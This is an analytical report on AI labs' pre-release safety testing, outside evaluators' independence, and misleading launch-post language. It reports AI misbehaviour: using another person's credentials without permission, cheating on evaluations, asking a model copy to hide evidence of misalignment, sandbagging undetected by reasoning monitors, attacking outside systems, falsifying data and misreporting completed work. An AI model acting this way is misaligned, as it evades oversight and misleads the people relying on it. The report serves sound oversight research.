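Anthropic said its alignment work involved "hundreds of hours of expert time", which may be comparable to the low estimate of 500 hours for GPT-4's outside experts. Most of the testing, by volume, was automated. In the main automated audit, one AI model played the users and another graded the conversations, with about 100,000 queries based on some 750 starting instructions. Anthropic noted that a test of this size is certain to miss some very rare failures.

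Some of the most useful findings came from Anthropic employees using early versions of Opus 4.6 for ordinary work. One employee asked the model to submit a code change, but it wasn't logged in to the service. It searched the company's systems, found a login token that it had identified as somebody else's, and used it without asking for access. This wasn't designed as a test, so the model's ability to recognise tests could not easily explain the behaviour. After seeing such incidents, Anthropic built new evaluations for them. These showed that Opus 4.6 was more likely than Opus 4.5 to take unapproved shortcuts when it operated a computer through the screen, and that instructions not to do so made no difference in that setting.

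## GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026: what makes an outside evaluation independent

Google and Anthropic both used outside testers, but their launch posts gave readers little way to check what the testers did. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026 is easier to check because METR published its own report on the model the same day. METR described what OpenAI gave it, what it found, and what OpenAI could have stopped it from publishing.

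### What OpenAI wrote about outside testing

Sol is the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI first opened it to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, and released it to the public on 9 July. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "spent multiple weeks finding weaknesses, pressure-testing our system, and hardening it" against attacks. It said it had also "worked with third-party testers to conduct extensive human expert red teaming", and that the red teaming would continue during the preview.

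"Multiple weeks" is more specific than the timing given in most launch posts, though it could mean two weeks or ten. Like GPT-4's six months, this period includes time spent fixing problems.

OpenAI made stronger claims in its post on the public release, *GPT‑5.6* (2026). It called the time before the release "our most extensive evaluation period yet" and wrote that it had run its "most intensive safety evaluations to date", partly with external experts. Its best evidence is the roughly 700,000 hours of chip time it used for automated red teaming, equivalent to about a thousand Nvidia A100 chips running day and night for four weeks. OpenAI gave no comparable figure for the number of people or days involved. The word "period" suggests a length of time, but without a start date for Sol's testing, outsiders can't compare it with the six months that OpenAI's president once said the company spent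 testing GPT-4.

The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes a narrower claim than the launch post, describing only OpenAI's safeguard testing as "more intensive than for any earlier release". A company can test its safeguards more intensively without examining the model's own behaviour any more closely.

OpenAI doesn't name any outside tester in the safety passages of either post. The third-party testers in the June post tried to get past the safeguards, while METR mainly measured what the model could do, so METR's report can't confirm or refute the claim about extensive red teaming. The report is better evidence about the capability testing with external experts that OpenAI mentioned in July.

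### What METR received

METR had access to Sol's final checkpoint, whereas its pre-launch work on o3 used earlier checkpoints. It also received a "railfree" version with fewer safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent, and shared some of its own benchmark scores and information about incidents in which the model misbehaved.

OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire from an earlier pilot, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents working inside their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot.

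This access removed some doubts about METR's earlier tests, such as whether results from an earlier checkpoint also held for the released model. But METR doesn't state how long it had access, so readers can't tell from its report how much of OpenAI's "multiple weeks" was available to an outside evaluator.

### Three answers from one test

METR tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, as it had for o3. Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

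Sol cheated so often that METR could not get a reliable figure. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software, though it noted that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect the rate.

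| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | |

For someone working 40 hours a week, these estimates range from a day and a half to almost seven weeks. The upper end of the widest interval is more than five years of work.

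A simplified example shows how the same runs can produce such different estimates. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 40 hours. It solves two without cheating, fails two and cheats on six. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 20%, and its time horizon is probably below 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80% and the horizon is probably above 40 hours. If the testers discard the six runs, the rate is 50%, but it is based on only four runs. None of these methods shows whether the model could have solved the six tasks without cheating.

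After discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated, METR had no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The highest estimate is also far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's ability. Running the same tasks for more days would probably not have helped much, because METR needed tasks that the model could not exploit.

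METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. The conclusion is plausible, but it is less independent than a measurement by METR would have been, because METR's own test had failed and it had to rely partly on OpenAI's results.

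The incidents that OpenAI had shared included attempts by Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported these attempts, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR also praised OpenAI for monitoring its internal use of the model and for not training the model to remove suspicious reasoning, since such training could teach Sol to hide its intentions.

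This is only weak reassurance. OpenAI's monitors caught behaviour that was fairly easy to see, and they might miss a model that hid its behaviour better. METR acknowledged that it might become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. It wrote that ordinary testing before release cannot rule this out, and that evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems to do so.

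### What OpenAI could have blocked

METR opened its report with a note on independence. It had worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication. According to METR, the two sides informally understood that the review was only for confidential information and intellectual property. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review.

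But METR warned readers that OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block us" from sharing any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore asked readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It still supported the arrangement as a way to develop methods without the extra friction of a formal oversight role.

The communications team's involvement is a little odd if the review was only about secrets, since such teams usually manage a company's public image. The team may have been coordinating the launch. METR's statement that nothing important changed is good evidence about this report, but not about what would have happened if METR had reached an alarming conclusion from private information.

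OpenAI's usual contract terms are also restrictive. Excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 require outside assessors to submit their work for written approval before publishing it. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement. Under one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. METR's contract may differ, and METR writes that it can freely publish whatever depended only on information that is now public. But if an evaluator can't reveal its contract terms, the public might never learn that a company had blocked a report. METR did describe OpenAI's veto, which gives readers a reason to discount METR's reassuring findings.

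The approval also had to come before the launch for the report to appear the same day. The dates on METR's list of evaluations show that it usually publishes its reports on OpenAI's models on launch day. It did so for o1-preview, GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but its report on GPT-4o came almost three months after the launch. Same-day publication gives readers the evaluator's findings alongside the company's announcement, but it also means that any argument over the text happens when the company has most at stake and the evaluator has little time.

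### Evaluators inside the companies

By September 2026, some evaluators thought that better testing just before release would not be enough. Apollo Research argued this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Its main example was an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack happened well before there was a final checkpoint to test. Apollo also argued that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model, for example on whether its monitors cover every internal use.

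That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun with a team from METR. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

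OpenAI announced its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Apollo will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training.

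The new arrangements allow much more time than earlier tests of finished models, and they cover different material.

| Evaluation | Access window | Versions or material | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on o3, April 2025 | 15 days | Earlier checkpoints | |
| METR on GPT-5, August 2025 | | Versions from before release, with their reasoning | OpenAI's approval required |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | | Final checkpoint, version with fewer safeguards, raw reasoning | OpenAI's approval required |
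| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Ongoing | Internal tools and information | No veto; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks | A few models and selected alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

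According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will take part in the pilot. If they work full-time, they will spend about 4,000 hours in total, twice the highest estimate for all of GPT-4's outside experts combined. But an evaluator's independence depends on who pays, who chooses the tests, who controls access and who may publish, not on how long the evaluator stays.

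### Money and other ties

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and says that no payment depends on the result. Some assessors decline. METR takes no payment, though it uses the access and tokens it gets from companies for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Transluce reports in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will also take no payment, though OpenAI will cover its computing costs and provide equipment and workspace.

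An evaluator that refuses AI companies' money can still have other ties to them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) flatly answers no. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

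The objection about authority is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic invited METR in and could ask it to leave. The social ties are also a conflict of interest, but they haven't stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. METR responded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." One critical review can't prove that friendships never soften METR's judgement, but it is evidence that METR doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes.

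Goodfire's position at OpenAI is different. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's findings will be read mainly by OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. The work may be useful, but it would be misleading for OpenAI to cite it as an independent check.

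### Choosing the tests and opening the doors

METR tested Sol with its own set of tasks, so OpenAI could not choose questions that suited the model. OpenAI has more influence over the subject of the new projects. It had already published the areas it wanted outside assessors to examine (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, September 2026). METR will set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but within one training run and the access OpenAI agrees to.

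Apollo will test four specific claims, including that training did not encourage models to undermine the controls on them and that OpenAI could detect reasoning about doing so. This is a reasonable way to organise an assessment because evidence could show any of the claims to be false. But the projects focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. Their results would be of little use in judging whether a released model could help someone make a biological weapon, even if OpenAI later described the projects in a launch post as extensive outside testing.

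OpenAI also keeps control over access. Transluce can ask for more material during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce can only send staff whom OpenAI approves, and OpenAI can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. That gives OpenAI some reason to grant reasonable requests.

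In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

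The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. The restrictions on conversations probably matter more than those on documents. An evaluator can only request a document it knows exists, and employees are often the ones who could mention it. An employee with doubts about a test may also be less willing to share them if the company has to know about the conversation first.

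Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to what the two chief executives promised. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

### Publishing without a veto

Anthropic has also given up the kind of veto that OpenAI had over the Sol report. It cannot block METR's publications (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), though it can require some redactions.

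In METR's first major report under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is believable, because a report on how AI speeds up research at one company could help its competitors do the same.

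METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether that material mattered. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know more about the gaps than if the material had been removed without explanation. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If so, other experts might have read it differently, and they can't check METR's judgement without seeing it.

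OpenAI's new assessors have similar rights to explain what is missing. Apollo says that OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The rule is stricter for what employees tell Apollo, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but gives the company some control over claims that only an insider could make.

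Transluce faces the tightest limit on publication. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and the board's safety committee will receive the full findings. But Transluce can publish results only about models that OpenAI has released, so the public will not learn what it found in the internal model, even if that model is more capable than any on sale.

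## GPT-6 Astra in 2026: a release delayed over safety

OpenAI kept to its launch date for GPT-4o even though testers ran short of time, and promised to allow more time in future. Two years later, it delayed a launch over safety. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that a coming model called Astra might be so good at hacking that it needed stronger safeguards before release. It began releasing the model, by then named GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

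The announcement followed several incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI was dealing with its consequences and Astra's test results in the same few weeks.

### From the first warning to the launch

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its evaluations "over the past few days", along with expert assessments, had led it to conclude the night before that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general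 instruction. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High.

OpenAI wrote that it had "scaled up robustness testing of our safeguards and security controls". It also planned to work with government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" to test what Astra could do. It named none of these agencies or organizations and gave no testing durations or release date.

The post doesn't contain the word "delay" either. A White House official told Axios that day that OpenAI had informed the administration of "their plans to delay the release" (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI adopted the word on 1 September, when it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" over the previous several weeks.

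| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July attack on Hugging Face | Paused one kind of training for two weeks |
| 6 August | Concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra |
| 7 August | Announced more testing and paused some internal work on Astra |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week training pause |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
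| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Began the release with a limited set of organisations |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra |

OpenAI had not announced a launch date for Astra before the delay, so outsiders can't tell exactly how long it lasted. If the planned date fell after 7 August, the delay was at most 27 days. Those 27 days included 18 full working days, fewer than the 20 in the European Union's code of practice, although some testing had started earlier.

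### Securing the systems and testing the model

Much of the work that summer went into the systems OpenAI uses to train and test its models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and used the time to improve the isolation of its research systems and extend its monitoring. It gave no exact dates, but later wrote that the pause followed the Hugging Face incident. If the pause was over by 18 August, as the wording suggests, it began by 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. That would make it a response to the attack rather than to Astra's test results.

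Better isolation makes a model less likely to harm anyone during a test, but it doesn't show testers how the model behaves. The work of improving isolation probably reduced the amount of testing in the short term. According to Axios, OpenAI staff said at a security conference in early August that the company was slowing down testing while it improved its security. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that "a significant number of workloads remain paused" until they met the new requirements, and that it was moving safety and alignment work to the secured systems first. At the launch, Axios wrote that OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing (*“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). That is true of part of the four weeks, but OpenAI has not published how much of that time went to testing and how much to security work.

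Some of the testing did need days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which Astra had to break into a widely used web browser without expert help. It succeeded after 29 hours, so a one-day test would have recorded a failure. The experts supervising it then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so stopping at that point would have overstated the result. Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official version.

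Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges based on real software and hardware. The model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI found the ability to carry out such an attack in longer experiments. A few days of testing were enough to raise the alarm in August because a single success can prove that a model has a dangerous skill, but a few days without a success would have been much weaker evidence that the model lacked it.

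### "Rigorous internal and external testing"

In the English text of *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, OpenAI called the model "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world". In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company wrote of its protections against hacking: "We have continued rigorous internal and external testing". *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter document from the same day, has a similar phrase about attempts to get past the safeguards, but the system card is more specific.

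| | Launch post | System card |
|---|---|---|
| Length of outside testing | Not given | Three days for Apollo Research; "limited" time for the UK AI Security Institute |
| Outside safety testers | None named | Apollo, the UK institute, Irregular, SecureBio and Gray Swan, plus four unnamed red-teaming companies |
| Unresolved findings | The model's reasoning is harder to monitor | The same finding in detail, and cases in which the model exceeded its task |

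The outsiders OpenAI did name in the launch post, such as Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, praised the model's abilities. As with o3, readers could not have learned from the post alone how to contact a safety tester.

The claim is also more modest than the one for GPT-5.6 Sol two months earlier, when OpenAI advertised its "most extensive evaluation period yet". The published figure for automated red teaming also fell, from roughly 700,000 hours of chip time for Sol to 200,000 for Astra. OpenAI says the new figure covers only one part of the work and that its attacking programs have become more efficient. The drop therefore doesn't show that OpenAI tested Astra less, but it doesn't support the idea that the safety delay brought a record amount of testing.

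OpenAI had acknowledged at GPT-4's launch that users could get around its safeguards. The main new admission in this post is that Astra was worse than the older model, Sol, in a way that matters for safety monitoring. OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, which is less reliable if the model can control how it writes that reasoning. In one test, OpenAI gave models instructions for writing their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In passages of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 61% of the time and Sol 16%.

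In another test, OpenAI told both models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read their reasoning caught Sol nearly every time, but caught Astra in fewer than 11% of cases. If the model tried to underperform secretly, OpenAI wrote in the card, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The result weakens one of the checks on low scores, though it doesn't show that Astra deceives without being told to. The weaker check matters little for the cybersecurity rating, because Astra scored high, but it matters more for AI self-improvement, where OpenAI rated Astra below High.

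### How well the alignment claim holds up

In its launch post, OpenAI supported its claim about alignment with a test inspired by the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and placed a tempting target outside the assigned one. Sol went after the forbidden target 48% of the time, and Astra never did.

In a similar test, the UK institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where the internet seemed to be open by accident. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions against outsiders in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute could not yet tell how much this influenced its behaviour. OpenAI included these results in the system card, but its launch post gave only the result of its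 own test, which found zero failures. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations, adding that the lack of failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

Better evidence for OpenAI's claim comes from a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had previously given to AI models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, but it still did better when OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model had voiced that suspicion. However, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less, so some of the improvement may be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Astra is probably better aligned than Sol, but "in the world"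 is a much larger claim, and most of the tests in the card compare Astra only with OpenAI's own models.

Apollo had three days to test Astra, the least of any tester whose schedule OpenAI published. For two of those days, it had high-volume access to a near-final version with readable reasoning. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote about being tested in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra so often showed awareness of being tested and the testing time was so short. It had reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 seven months earlier.

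The UK institute also wrote that limited time had reduced the depth of its work on monitoring, and it could not finish its tests of Astra acting as an agent. The delay therefore did little to help two of the outside groups examining the questions that worried OpenAI most. OpenAI doesn't explain why Apollo had only three days. The near-final version may have been ready only in late August, or the new security rules may have delayed outside access. Either way, OpenAI could have given Apollo more time by postponing the launch again.

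### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, less than four weeks after the launch, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that internal tests had found the model worse than its predecessor in two ways (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

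The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* concerns this cancellation, not the August delay. The British press service does not name the model in its introduction, but it published the comments on 29 September, and the experts discuss the two faults that Jain described. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to pass the tests it had failed may leave the underlying problem in place. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought it peculiar that anyone would debate withholding such a model, and compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that OpenAI had not released enough information to judge how likely the model was to cause harm.

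### Test results or outside pressure

One reading of these events is that testing can stop a launch. OpenAI's framework, published in December 2023, long before Astra, required stronger safeguards for a Critical model. When tests suggested that Astra had reached that level, OpenAI announced the consequences the next day, before it was sure of the rating. The delay also put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. In February, Anthropic had dropped its own commitment to pause training, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while others continued. In August it said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

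The other reading is that OpenAI delayed the release under outside pressure, which gave it good reason to be seen to slow down. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* describes that pressure in the days around the announcement. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general had told OpenAI that it might have broken the law. Representative Greg Casar wanted the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to testify, and protesters had gathered outside one of OpenAI's offices. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said the companies were moving so fast "that they are not taking the time to do things well". The White House was also designing a process for evaluating models before release.

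Outside events better explain the training pause, and test results better explain the delayed release. These explanations overlap, because OpenAI and the UK institute both designed new tests of Astra around recent incidents. Pressure may also explain why OpenAI announced its concerns so promptly and publicly. In 2024, the public learned about GPT-4o's compressed week of safety testing from the press rather than from OpenAI.

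The August delay is limited evidence that tests can stop a launch, because OpenAI intended to release Astra all along. The tests changed the date and the safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* said "the real test" was whether the framework would hold under commercial pressure. GPT-6.1 Astra is a stronger example, since OpenAI gave up a planned product because of internal test results and reported no incident involving that model. But OpenAI gave up less than it would have by cancelling GPT-6 Astra, because customers could keep using the existing version while OpenAI worked on its successor.

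### November: a new version and doubts among staff

In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company's ability to rely on reading models' reasoning was "progressively diminishing", and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), it reported scores close to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests and fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests, the new model was more likely to fail to mention something that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI said extra instructions in Codex make these omissions much rarer.

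Such omissions resemble the dishonest reporting that helped stop GPT-6.1 Astra, though failing to mention a missing file may be much less serious than giving a false account of what the model did. Outsiders can't tell how much of the earlier problem OpenAI fixed without both models' scores on the same tests.

System card passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The same alignment score is therefore weaker evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is aligned than it was for GPT-6 Astra. In the earlier card, OpenAI promised not to let monitoring weaken past a certain limit unless it found other ways to show that its models stay aligned in new situations. The card did not specify that limit, so readers can't tell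 how close GPT-6.2 Astra is to it.

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. According to Axios, these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

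OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Neither reply contradicts the employees, but "many" is vague, and people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. The report is also about how the models behave, so it isn't evidence that anyone had too little time to test them. The summer's incidents support Anthropic's point about internal models, because they happened during testing rather than through a public release. A company that keeps a model internal has no launch at which to publish a claim about testing, and outsiders may never learn what the tests found.

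## What the phrases tell a reader about duration, scope and independence

Most claims about testing in launch posts are either true or too vague to disprove. OpenAI may well have given o3 its most rigorous safety program up to that point, even if some testers had less than a week. But someone who reads that claim and pictures months of work by independent experts has formed a false belief. Philosophers have explained how a true sentence can mislead, and psychologists have measured how often true claims in advertisements do so.

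### Saying and implying

In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) distinguished what speakers say from what they imply by saying it. He observed that people in conversation normally cooperate. They give as much information as the other person needs, assert only what they believe and have evidence for, stay on topic and try to be clear. Listeners count on this, so if the literal words would be an odd thing for a cooperative person to say, they look for a further thought that would make sense of the words and assume the speaker meant that too.

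In one of Grice's examples, a driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The answer would be useless if the passer-by thought the garage was closed, so the driver infers that it is probably open and has petrol to sell. But the passer-by has said only where the garage is, which would be true even if the garage were closed.

Readers can reason the same way about "extensive external red teaming". The company mentions the testing while introducing a product it wants people to use, so readers assume it was mentioned because it gives them a reason to trust the product. They then infer that the testing was long and independent enough to do that.

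Grice also gives a way to distinguish implied claims from stated ones. A speaker can cancel an implied claim by adding a clause, without contradicting anything already said. "There is a garage round the corner, but it's closed" is consistent, and so is "The model underwent extensive external red teaming, most of it in the last week." OpenAI could not have added "but only 40 experts took part" to its claim about "70+ external experts" for GPT-4o without contradicting itself, because it had stated the number.

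What people infer from an omission depends on what they already know. Grice imagines a teacher who recommends a student for a philosophy job by praising only his English and his attendance. The reader concludes that the student is bad at philosophy, because the teacher must know more and knows that the reader wants more. A specialist may similarly conclude from a launch post without testing dates that the company had no impressive figure to give. Most of the public doesn't know that such figures exist, so the omission gives them no reason for doubt.

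In Grice's example of a reference letter, the teacher leaves things out openly and expects the reader to notice. Grice warns that someone who quietly gives less information than the conversation requires is liable to mislead. A company that can't give dates can avoid misleading readers by saying that it doesn't disclose them.

### Whether misleading is better than lying

Jennifer Saul, a philosopher of language at the University of Waterloo, roughly defines lying and deliberately misleading in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood* (2021). A liar knowingly says something false, intending to deceive, while a deliberately misleading speaker says something true, intending it to lead the audience to a false belief. In Saul's example, someone with no expertise in statistics would lie by saying "I'm an expert on statistics", but could mislead by truthfully saying they had appeared on a United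 Nations panel about statistics.

Both definitions require intent, and nobody outside the companies knows what the people who wrote these launch posts intended. An employee might copy "extensive" from the previous announcement without knowing how long the testers had, and the phrase can still mislead people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer regulator, also asks whether a claim or omission is likely to mislead.

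Philosophers disagree about whether misleading is any better than lying. In *Just go ahead and lie* (2012), Saul argues that it isn't, if the two acts are otherwise the same. *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* contrasts her argument with Seana Shiffrin's view that lying is distinctively wrong. In *You shall not lie nor mislead (unless it is a need)*, Huete Rodríguez (2023) reviews the main positions, including a recent argument for the traditional view, and agrees with Saul that there is no reason to prefer misleading.

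It is a poor excuse for a misleading launch post that readers drew the false conclusion themselves and could have asked a question first. A web page can't answer questions, and often the company hasn't published the missing information anywhere else.

A stronger defence is that people who never state a falsehood remain reliable about whatever they do state. A careful reader can trust that at least 70 outside experts worked on GPT-4o and can start asking what they did. If OpenAI had invented the number, the reader wouldn't have even that to start from. Literal truth is therefore of some use to specialists, but it does little for people who read only the launch post.

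### The words one at a time

The meanings of "extensive" and "rigorous" depend on a standard, which launch posts rarely state. Testing by seventy people for ten hours each could count as extensive, and so could testing by six people for four months. Readers have to supply their own standard, perhaps from car crash tests or drug trials, which may last far longer than the tests of an AI model. "Rigorous" doesn't refer to time, so a company can truthfully use it to describe a very short test.

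Adding "most" and "to date" provides a standard, but, as with o3, that standard is only the company's own past testing. If a company's earlier programmes deserved two, three and four marks out of ten, one that deserves five is its most rigorous to date. The claim is also easy to repeat at every launch, because companies can reuse old tests and add a few new ones. It can remain true even if one part of the testing gets worse, as happened with o3, when testers had less time.

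"External" means only that the testers were not employees. Their independence depends mostly on other things, such as their pay and their right to publish. The word covers contractors hired to attack a model for a fixed fee as well as the auditors readers may have in mind, who must follow professional rules about conflicts of interest. It also covers METR, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol under an agreement that let OpenAI block parts of its report.

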